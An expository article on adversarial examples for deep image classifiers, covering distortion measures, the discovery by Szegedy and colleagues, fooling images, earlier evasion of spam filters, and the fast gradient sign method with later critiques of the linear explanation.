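# Adversarial perturbations of deep image classifiers and their internal representations, and the early defences against them

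## Image classifiers, their gradients and the size of a change to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a machine-learning model err. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image classifiers have adversarial examples. Many researchers have since studied how to compute them, why they exist and whether anyone can build a network without them.

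### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A grey image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour image has 3hw because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns one label from a fixed set.

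A deep network computes the function in stages, the layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced and returns a new list. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

φₖ(x) = max(0, Wₖx + bₖ)

The zeroing step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without a non-linear step between them, successive matrix multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything new. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A convolutional layer slides the same small block of weights across the image, computing the same local pattern score at each position. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the result.

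A layer's outputs are called its activations. The vector of activations that an image x produces at a layer is the image's representation at that layer, which Szegedy and colleagues write as φ(x). An image therefore has one representation at each layer of a network, and these representations contain different numbers of activations.

The last layer returns one number per class. These class scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A final function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Z(x) stands for the logits and the full network is F(x) = softmax(Z(x)). For a class c with logit z꜀ the probability is

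p꜀ = exp(z꜀) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where k is the number of classes. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class can gain probability because its own logit went up or because the other logits went down. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore maximised a class's logit to compute an image as typical as possible of that class. Maximising the probability could have lowered the other classes' logits instead.

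The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class is the one at 0.67, and 2.41 if it is the one at 0.09. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled images, and they stay fixed afterwards.

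### Three datasets and one network

The early work repeatedly uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and the version used in its yearly recognition challenge has 1.2 million training images in 1000 classes.

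The early experiments on ImageNet used AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. Its error rate on that year's benchmark was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) singles out this gap as the most notable result of its time for convolutional networks. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, of which the first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, with 4096, 4096 and 1000 outputs. The final 1000 outputs are the logits, and the layer before them represents an image as a vector of 4096 numbers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) used Caffenet, a near-copy of AlexNet that came with the Caffe software library, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*.

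### Derivatives with respect to the pixels

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls when that weight increases slightly. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, and the backpropagation algorithm computes it.

Backpropagation works in two passes. The forward pass runs an image through the network and stores the activations of every layer. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. With a softmax and cross-entropy, it first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. In the example with three classes, if the first is correct, that gives −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. So raising the first logit would lower the loss, and raising either of the others would increase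 it.

From there each step uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix W with zeros in the rows of units whose output was zero. Multiplying the derivatives at the layer's output by this matrix gives the derivatives at its input, which are also the derivatives at the output of the layer below. The algorithm also combines the incoming derivatives with the stored activations to get the derivatives for each layer's weights.

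When the backward pass reaches the first layer, one more multiplication gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. Training doesn't use this input gradient, because the training images stay fixed. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that it comes from the same backward pass as the weight gradient, so computing it takes almost no extra work. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the network would take 268,203 extra runs for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

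Simonyan and colleagues made use of exactly this. They held the weights fixed and ran backpropagation down to the pixels of an image I₀. Near I₀, the score S of a class is then roughly a linear function of the image,

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. The entries of w with the largest magnitude mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to find where in a photograph the object was, but someone who wants to change the network's answer needs the same list, and most of the attacks of the period start from it. The approximation holds only in some neighbourhood of I₀, and nothing in the formula reveals how large that neighbourhood is.

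Backpropagation can also start from a number other than the loss, such as one logit or the distance between a hidden layer's activations and a chosen vector, and compute that number's derivatives with respect to the pixels.

### Four measures of distortion

Let r be the changed image minus the original, with n values r₁ to rₙ. The distortion is the size of r, and researchers have measured it in four main ways.

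| Measure | Definition | Largest possible value for an MNIST digit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many of the values are not zero | 784 |
| L2 | √(r₁² + … + rₙ²) | 28 |
| L-infinity | the largest absolute value in r | 1 |
| Root mean square | √((r₁² + … + rₙ²) / n) | 1 |

L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. All three are Lp norms, which are calculated by raising the absolute value of each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root (L0 and L-infinity are the extreme cases). The root mean square is the L2 length divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image.

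In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues gave distortions as root mean squares. Most later papers use the L2 length, which is the root mean square multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels. One of Szegedy and colleagues' figures for MNIST is 0.062. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the L2 length is 0.062 × √784, or about 1.74.

Very different changes can have almost the same L2 length. If every pixel of the 784-pixel digit image shifts by 0.062, L0 is 784, L-infinity is 0.062 and L2 is 1.74. If three pixels go from black to white and the rest don't change, L0 is 3, L-infinity is 1 and L2 is √3, or about 1.73. The root mean square change also rounds to 0.062 in this second case.

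L2 also grows with the size of the image. Shifting every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by one step out of 255 gives an L2 length of about 2.03 and a root mean square of only 0.004. That L2 length is more than the 1.74 on the digit, although Carlini and Wagner describe a change confined to the lowest-order bit of each pixel as impossible to detect visually. L2 figures are therefore comparable only between images with the same number of values.

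Papers also differ in smaller ways that can mislead anyone comparing them. L2, L-infinity and root-mean-square figures are all 255 times larger on a scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1. For colour images, some researchers count each changed colour value in L0, while others count a pixel once, however many of its three values changed. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 in passing as "root-mean-square", though their formula does not divide by n.

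Epsilon is the largest distortion that an attacker may use. Its meaning depends on the distance measure and the scale of the pixel values. An L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to eight steps out of 255, while an L2 epsilon of the same size would allow almost no change.

### Distortion and what people notice

All of these measures are poor proxies for whether a person would see the difference. People can notice a change that is small by these measures and miss one that is large.

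*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) starts from the fact that two images can look alike and still be far apart in Lp distance. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32 by 32 colour picture matters little to a viewer but changes the value of nearly every pixel. In the paper's two examples, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.

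Sharif and colleagues then showed with 399 participants that images can be close by these measures and still look different to people. A member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants gave the original digit only 3% of the time, against 95% for the unedited images. For CIFAR-10, the team made two sets of altered images, all at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals. Participants labelled 89% of the images correctly when the changes were chosen to preserve local structure, and 57% when they were chosen to disrupt it. The second set was built to confuse people, and Sharif and colleagues note that the changes in published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible. A lower limit on the distance might also leave no room for adversarial examples.

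In a more direct test, reported in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people strengthen a perturbation with an arrow key until they could just notice it. A perturbation that changes s values by the same amount a has an Lp size of a × s^(1/p), wherever those values are in the image. So if human vision followed any Lp norm, people would notice two such changes with equal s at the same a. When 288 red values were changed in a picture of a cat, the median threshold of the 42 participants was 62 steps out of 255 with the values scattered at random and 37 with them around the eyes, a difference that no choice of p can explain.

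Sen and colleagues tried several measures, and the rarely used L3 norm came closest to the human data. It did better than a structural similarity index designed for judging image quality and distances between representations in a network's last hidden layer. Participants could always look back at the original image to compare, so someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice less.

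Researchers use these norms partly from habit. Sen and colleagues found 27 widely cited papers that used them in attacks, half of them because other papers had. L-infinity was also justified on the grounds that digital devices round away changes below a certain size, a choice that *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls "reasonable but arbitrary". The better argument for norms is that they are quick to compute and set the same limit on the size of a change for everyone, so attacks can be compared. Their mismatch with human vision doesn't matter when epsilon is so small that no change within the limit is visible, but at larger values a person has to look at the images.

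### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker. An untargeted attack can use any wrong class, of which ImageNet has 999, and is easier because the attacker can take whichever one requires the smallest change to the image.

Results for targeted attacks depend on how the researchers chose the target class. Carlini and Wagner report results separately for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. They note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest-case attack needs no change to the other 20% of images, which lowers the average distortion.

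In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can therefore run backpropagation to the pixels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also includes the training data in its definition, but computing the input gradient does not require it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the network and can at most submit images and read the outputs.

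NIST acknowledges that full knowledge of the network is a very strong assumption about an attacker, but justifies it as a test against the worst case. A white-box attacker can do anything that a less informed one can, so if no white-box attacker can fool a network with a change within epsilon, no other attacker can either.

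## The discovery: the nearest image that a network gets wrong

According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in December 2013 while trying to see what deep networks had learned, not while trying to attack them. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the search to repaint the background or reshape the object.

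### The minimum-distortion problem

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Take a classifier f, an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. Then find the r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where ‖r‖₂ is the L2 length of the change. The first condition demands the chosen wrong label. The second keeps x + r a valid image. The solution is the closest image to x that the network labels l. If several are equally close, any of them will do.

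An exact solution is hard to compute. The label stays the same while the pixels change and then suddenly jumps, so its derivative gives no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

This loss compares the network's output with the wrong label l, so lowering it raises the probability of l. The positive number c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is very high, the solution is the unchanged image, with a large loss, while if c is very low, it is a heavily changed image that the network labels l with near certainty. The useful value is in between, at the largest c for which the label still changes.

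For a fixed c, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. Like gradient descent, it repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a step. It also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps. The "box" is the allowed range of each pixel. An outer loop, the line search, reruns the algorithm with different values of c.

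In the formula, c multiplies the distortion, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the label l. The paper instead describes the line search as looking for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, multiplied the loss by the constant and described how to search for its value. They started with a tiny constant, at which the attack fails, and doubled it until the attack succeeded. Then they repeatedly tried the midpoint between the highest failing value and the lowest successful one, starting each run from the last solution. The attack solves only for the pixel changes, from 784 for a digit to 146,523 for the ImageNet network they used. Training adjusts far more weights than that, which is why an algorithm as elaborate as L-BFGS is practical here. It is still slow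 for generating many adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it reliable but said it takes too much computation to run inside a training loop.

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no dips apart from the lowest one). A deep network's loss is not convex as a function of the pixels, so L-BFGS can settle in a higher dip and may miss a closer image with the label l. Every distortion it finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum. Tabacof and Valle point out that if the attacker accepts any wrong label, the problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier.

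### What the search found

Szegedy and colleagues tried the method on small classifiers for MNIST digits, AlexNet, and QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example close to the original.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows photographs that AlexNet classified correctly but labelled "ostrich" after they were perturbed. The photographs were chosen at random, and none were left out. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.006508 as a root mean square, or about 1.7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For QuocNet, a car detector was trained on the features of the last layer, and it failed to recognise cars in slightly altered pictures.

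An experiment on MNIST measured the average distortion needed to bring a classifier's accuracy on the training images down to zero. Three of the classifiers were linear, with a softmax directly on the pixels. They differed in the strength, λ, of their weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
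| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Fooling the linear classifier with the least weight decay took about as much distortion as fooling the networks with hidden layers, so depth can't be the whole cause. Stronger weight decay made the linear classifier harder to fool, but at λ = 1 it got a fifth of the unaltered test digits wrong and still had adversarial examples at a distortion of 0.14. The autoencoder, whose hidden layer had first learned to reproduce the input image, did better. Fooling it took about a third more distortion than fooling the network with 200 units per layer, and its test error was only slightly higher.

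The AlexNet figure is about a ninth of the figure for the 100-unit network, but the AlexNet perturbation has the greater L2 length. Its length is about 2.6 for a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels (the input size of the Caffe version of AlexNet), compared with 1.62 for a digit.

### Why random noise does so much less

Small random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial examples with a distortion of 0.063 brought accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made the 100-unit network misclassify only 5% of the images, while adversarial perturbations about a fifth as large made it misclassify all of them.

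High-dimensional geometry explains much of this. Noise with standard deviation σ on each of 784 pixels moves the image about 28σ in total, but typically only about σ along any one direction fixed in advance, because the rest is spread over the other 783 dimensions. Suppose the nearest wrong label begins at a flat boundary 1.62 away. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image 2.8 in total, but typically only about 0.1 towards the boundary. An adversarial perturbation points straight at the boundary, so a length of 1.62 is enough to reach it.

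A network can pass any test with random noise and still have an adversarial example close to every image. Random noise is unlikely to change the label unless it is strong enough to ruin the image, but an adversarial perturbation can change the label even when it is too weak to see.

### Local smoothness and the "pockets"

Szegedy and colleagues took their results as evidence against an assumption that researchers rarely stated. People valued deep networks for generalising to images far from any training example, such as the same object seen from another side. They assumed that the networks also generalised to images very close to a training example. In the paper's terms, there should be a small radius ε around a training image x such that the network gives x + r a high probability of the correct class whenever ‖r‖ < ε. Many older methods depend on this kind of smoothness, and it seems safe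 to expect for images, since an invisible change does not normally turn one object into another.

The abstract goes further and calls the networks' input-output mappings "fairly discontinuous". Strictly speaking, the mappings are continuous, because each layer is. Around each image is some radius within which the label can't change, but for most images that radius is smaller than the smallest change a person would notice.

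A classifier can do well on a test set even though nearly every image in it has a misclassified neighbour. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his reading-group slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), pointed to the training data as an explanation. Even 10 million images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and nothing in the training objective rewards smooth behaviour inside those gaps, so on this view the training worked as designed.

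Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, and so almost never appear in a test set, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one is close to virtually every test image. They called these examples low-probability "pockets" and admitted that they did not know how often they occur.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of a classifier that scores perfectly on random tests but makes errors arbitrarily close to every input. It sorts real numbers into positive and negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so random tests don't reveal the errors. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.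 Tanay and Griffin note that the example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

The comparison with rational numbers can't hold literally for a neural network. The logits change continuously with the pixels, so if one class leads at x by any margin, it also leads at every image close enough to x. A correctly labelled image therefore has a small ball around it that contains no errors, and an adversarial example with a clear winning class has a small ball of other adversarial examples around it. A rational number has no such neighbourhood, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

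Tabacof and Valle tested how isolated adversarial images are. They made 125 for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They added noise to each image, with variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation, and checked the labels of 100 noisy samples at each level. Removing the wrong label completely took considerably stronger noise than the original perturbation, especially on OverFeat. The original images were even more stable. Results varied widely between images, with some adversarial labels disappearing under weak noise and others persisting at nearly every level. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had also found that the regions of adversarial images were relatively large and locally continuous, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

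This rules out isolated points, but it is only weak evidence that the regions are wide. Random noise moves an image very little in any single direction, so an image can stay inside a region under a lot of noise even if the region is thin compared with the distance back to the original image.

The linear classifiers are a bigger problem for the guess about pockets. In a linear classifier, the images with a given label form one connected region with flat sides. This region has no pockets, yet a distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation without pockets, in which the boundary between two classes runs close to the real images. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, had already dropped the idea that extreme non-linearity caused the errors.

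### Fooling images

A year after the discovery, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, reported almost the opposite mistake. They produced what they called fooling images, which no person would recognise as anything but which networks classified with over 99% confidence.

Most of the images came from an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one of them, changes it at random, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel mutates independently, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repeated patterns. People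 had used the same encoding to breed recognisable pictures on a website, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their images would be recognisable too.

Both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations against a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. The ImageNet classifier, the Caffe version of AlexNet, was harder to fool. The static images had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though they passed 99% for 45 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Following the gradient of a class's probability up from a nearly blank image also produced images classified with 99.99% confidence.

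An adversarial example begins as a real photograph, stays close to it, and has a correct label that any viewer could give. A fooling image has no original, so its distortion is undefined, and the correct answer would be that it shows none of the classes. A softmax cannot give that answer, because the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, and that the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that real members of the class occupy. On this account, fooling images lie deep inside a class's region and far from any real image, while a minimum-distortion adversarial example has only just crossed a boundary.

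They also tried to fix the problem by adding a class for fooling images and retraining the network. On MNIST, evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to detect the encoding, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new class.

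### Evasion before deep networks

Many papers date the study of such attacks to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. Biggio and Roli object that the field is ten years older and began with work on spam filters.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had already posed nearly the same optimisation problem in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their spam filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a score for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each change to a feature has a cost to the spammer. The "minimum cost camouflage" of a message is the nearest message that the filter lets through, where distance is the total cost of the changes. The spammer sends it only if that cost is less than the gain from getting through.

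Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) instead let the attacker only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a dictionary of 23,000 English words to add or remove. In the runs where the attack got started, the median disguise took 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against the other. Both were within 17% of the minimum possible, but the attacker needed a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively, to find them.

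These filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of malicious PDF files in which the strongest attack got only 0.025% of the files past a non-linear detector, but that attack had been designed for linear classifiers. The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which used the gradient to attack non-linear classifiers, including neural networks.

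They fixed a maximum distance and searched within it for the input that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence, rather than looking for the smallest change that alters the label. They argued that an input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by moving the threshold a little. On MNIST, they altered an image of a 3 so that a linear classifier trained on 100 digits labelled it a 7. The attack could change the pixels by a total of 5,000 grey levels, and the result did not have to look unaltered. On PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but not remove it, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their output was so flat around most malicious files that the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. The attack worked on them too after the addition of a term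 that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones.

Evasion and gradient attacks on neural networks both predate the work of Szegedy and colleagues, which surprised people because the changes needed were so small. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples* that earlier attackers could change even every character of an email, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change possible. A spammer doesn't mind if the reader notices odd words, as long as the message still sells something. Szegedy and colleagues showed that one of the best image classifiers of the day would give a chosen wrong label to a photograph that looked unchanged, and that many of the same examples also fooled separately trained networks. They also gave adversarial examples their name.

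Both ways of posing the problem are still used. Biggio and Roli recommend the smallest change that causes an error for measuring a classifier's sensitivity, and the most confident error within a limit on the change for judging its security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

### Single units and random directions

The 2013 paper opens with a different finding, about what the hidden layers represent. Researchers often tried to interpret a hidden unit by collecting the images that activated it most. If a unit's top MNIST images all had a round stroke at the bottom, for example, they might call the unit a detector for that stroke. In symbols, they looked for the images x that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's representation of x and eᵢ is a vector that picks out unit i.

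Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the units of the layer in random proportions. The images with the highest ⟨φ(x), v⟩ seemed to have as much in common as those with the highest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, both on MNIST and in AlexNet. They concluded that the information about meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units.

The evidence was rows of pictures, judged by eye. Shalizi objected in his slides that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, even random lists of words. In a fair test, viewers would also have said how much meaning they saw in randomly chosen sets of images.

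By 2025, interpretability researchers commonly looked for meaningful directions in a layer instead of meaningful units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. But they did not treat all directions as equally meaningful. They commonly trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find a set of directions of which only a few are active for any one input, expecting these to be easier to interpret than single units or random mixtures of units.

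## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in December 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. They started from the fact that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. Their argument also led to an attack that requires computing only one gradient.

### Many small changes that add up

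Take a single unit with weights w, which computes the sum wᵀx from an image x with n pixels. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum to

wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The weighted sum rises most if every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε, which gives the perturbation η = ε sign(w). If the image has n pixels and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the sum rises by εmn. This rise grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

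With 784 weights of size 0.05, as for an MNIST digit, and ε = 0.25, each pixel contributes 0.0125 and the sum shifts by 9.8. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √784 × 0.0125, or 0.35. Both perturbations are the same size by all four measures of distortion, but the first typically shifts the sum 28 times as far. The ratio is √n, so for a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels it is about 393.

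If a two-class classifier turns this sum into a probability, a shift of 9.8 can lower its confidence in the right class from 99% to about 0.5%. The random shift of 0.35 would typically leave it between 98% and 100%.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by arguing that these are nearly linear too, because people design them that way to make them easier to train. A ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged, and a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions of its input. Older sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but practitioners tune them to stay in the steep, nearly straight part in the middle. On this view, the near-linearity that helps with training also makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

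This part of the argument is a hypothesis, because a ReLU network is exactly linear only within regions where the same units are active, and its design does not guarantee that these regions are large compared with ε. Sabour and colleagues later tested the linearity assumption on hidden layers.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

If the network is nearly linear around x, so is its loss J. With g as the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels,

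J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ

Each term gᵢηᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and biases and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while L-BFGS repeats both many times. In this form it is untargeted, because it only raises the loss on the correct label.

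The method also uses the full distortion allowed instead of looking for the smallest change that works. At ε = 0.25, it changes nearly every pixel of a digit by 0.25, giving the perturbation an L2 length of about 7. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average of only 1.62 to fool their network with two layers of 100 units.

For logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is exact. With labels y of 1 and −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), which rises as y(wᵀx + b) falls. Because that quantity is linear in x, the perturbation that raises the loss most, when each pixel can change by at most ε, is −εy sign(w), the same one the gradient formula gives. It lowers y(wᵀx + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary test digits and 99% on digits perturbed in this way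 with ε = 0.25.

The attack also worked on classifiers with more classes and on deep networks, which gave their wrong answers with high confidence.

| Classifier | Data | Epsilon | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax directly on the pixels | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

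An epsilon of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes to the digits are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the value by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people easily read the perturbed digits. The CIFAR-10 value applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also showed an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network from Google, labelled differently after a change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

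These results are good evidence that the loss is roughly linear over a distance of ε. If it curved sharply, the gradient at the original image would often point the wrong way. But the attack's success shows only that linearity is enough for it to work, not why the gradient is so large in directions that mean nothing to a person.

### Tests of rival explanations

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a 4 along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recording all ten logits of a maxout network as ε varied. The logits followed nearly straight line segments, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε, while the correct label appeared only in a narrow range around the original image. Scattered pockets would have made the label change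 back and forth as ε varied, though the test covered only one image and one direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples result from quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random starting points and averaged them. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 computed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, no better than the 89.4% of a single network. Perturbations computed against just one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, so the members must share most of the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the networks all resembling the same linear classifier.

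"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also considered whether a network would resist adversarial examples if it had to model what real images look like as well as tell classes apart. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify, misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25. The paper acknowledged that other kinds of generative training might still help.

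The linear explanation also explains fooling images. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so an image unlike any real one can get an extreme score. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images and a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from the training data, made no errors. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise produced a fooling image of a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had used thousands of generations of evolution.

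### Objections to the linear explanation

In the best-known critique, Tanay and Griffin dispute the inference that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable. If weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the number of pixels, n, increases, the perturbation's contribution to a unit's sum and the image's own contribution, wᵀx, both grow in proportion to n, so the ratio between them stays constant.

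To demonstrate this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the perturbations were no harder to see in the larger images, which had 51 times as many pixels.

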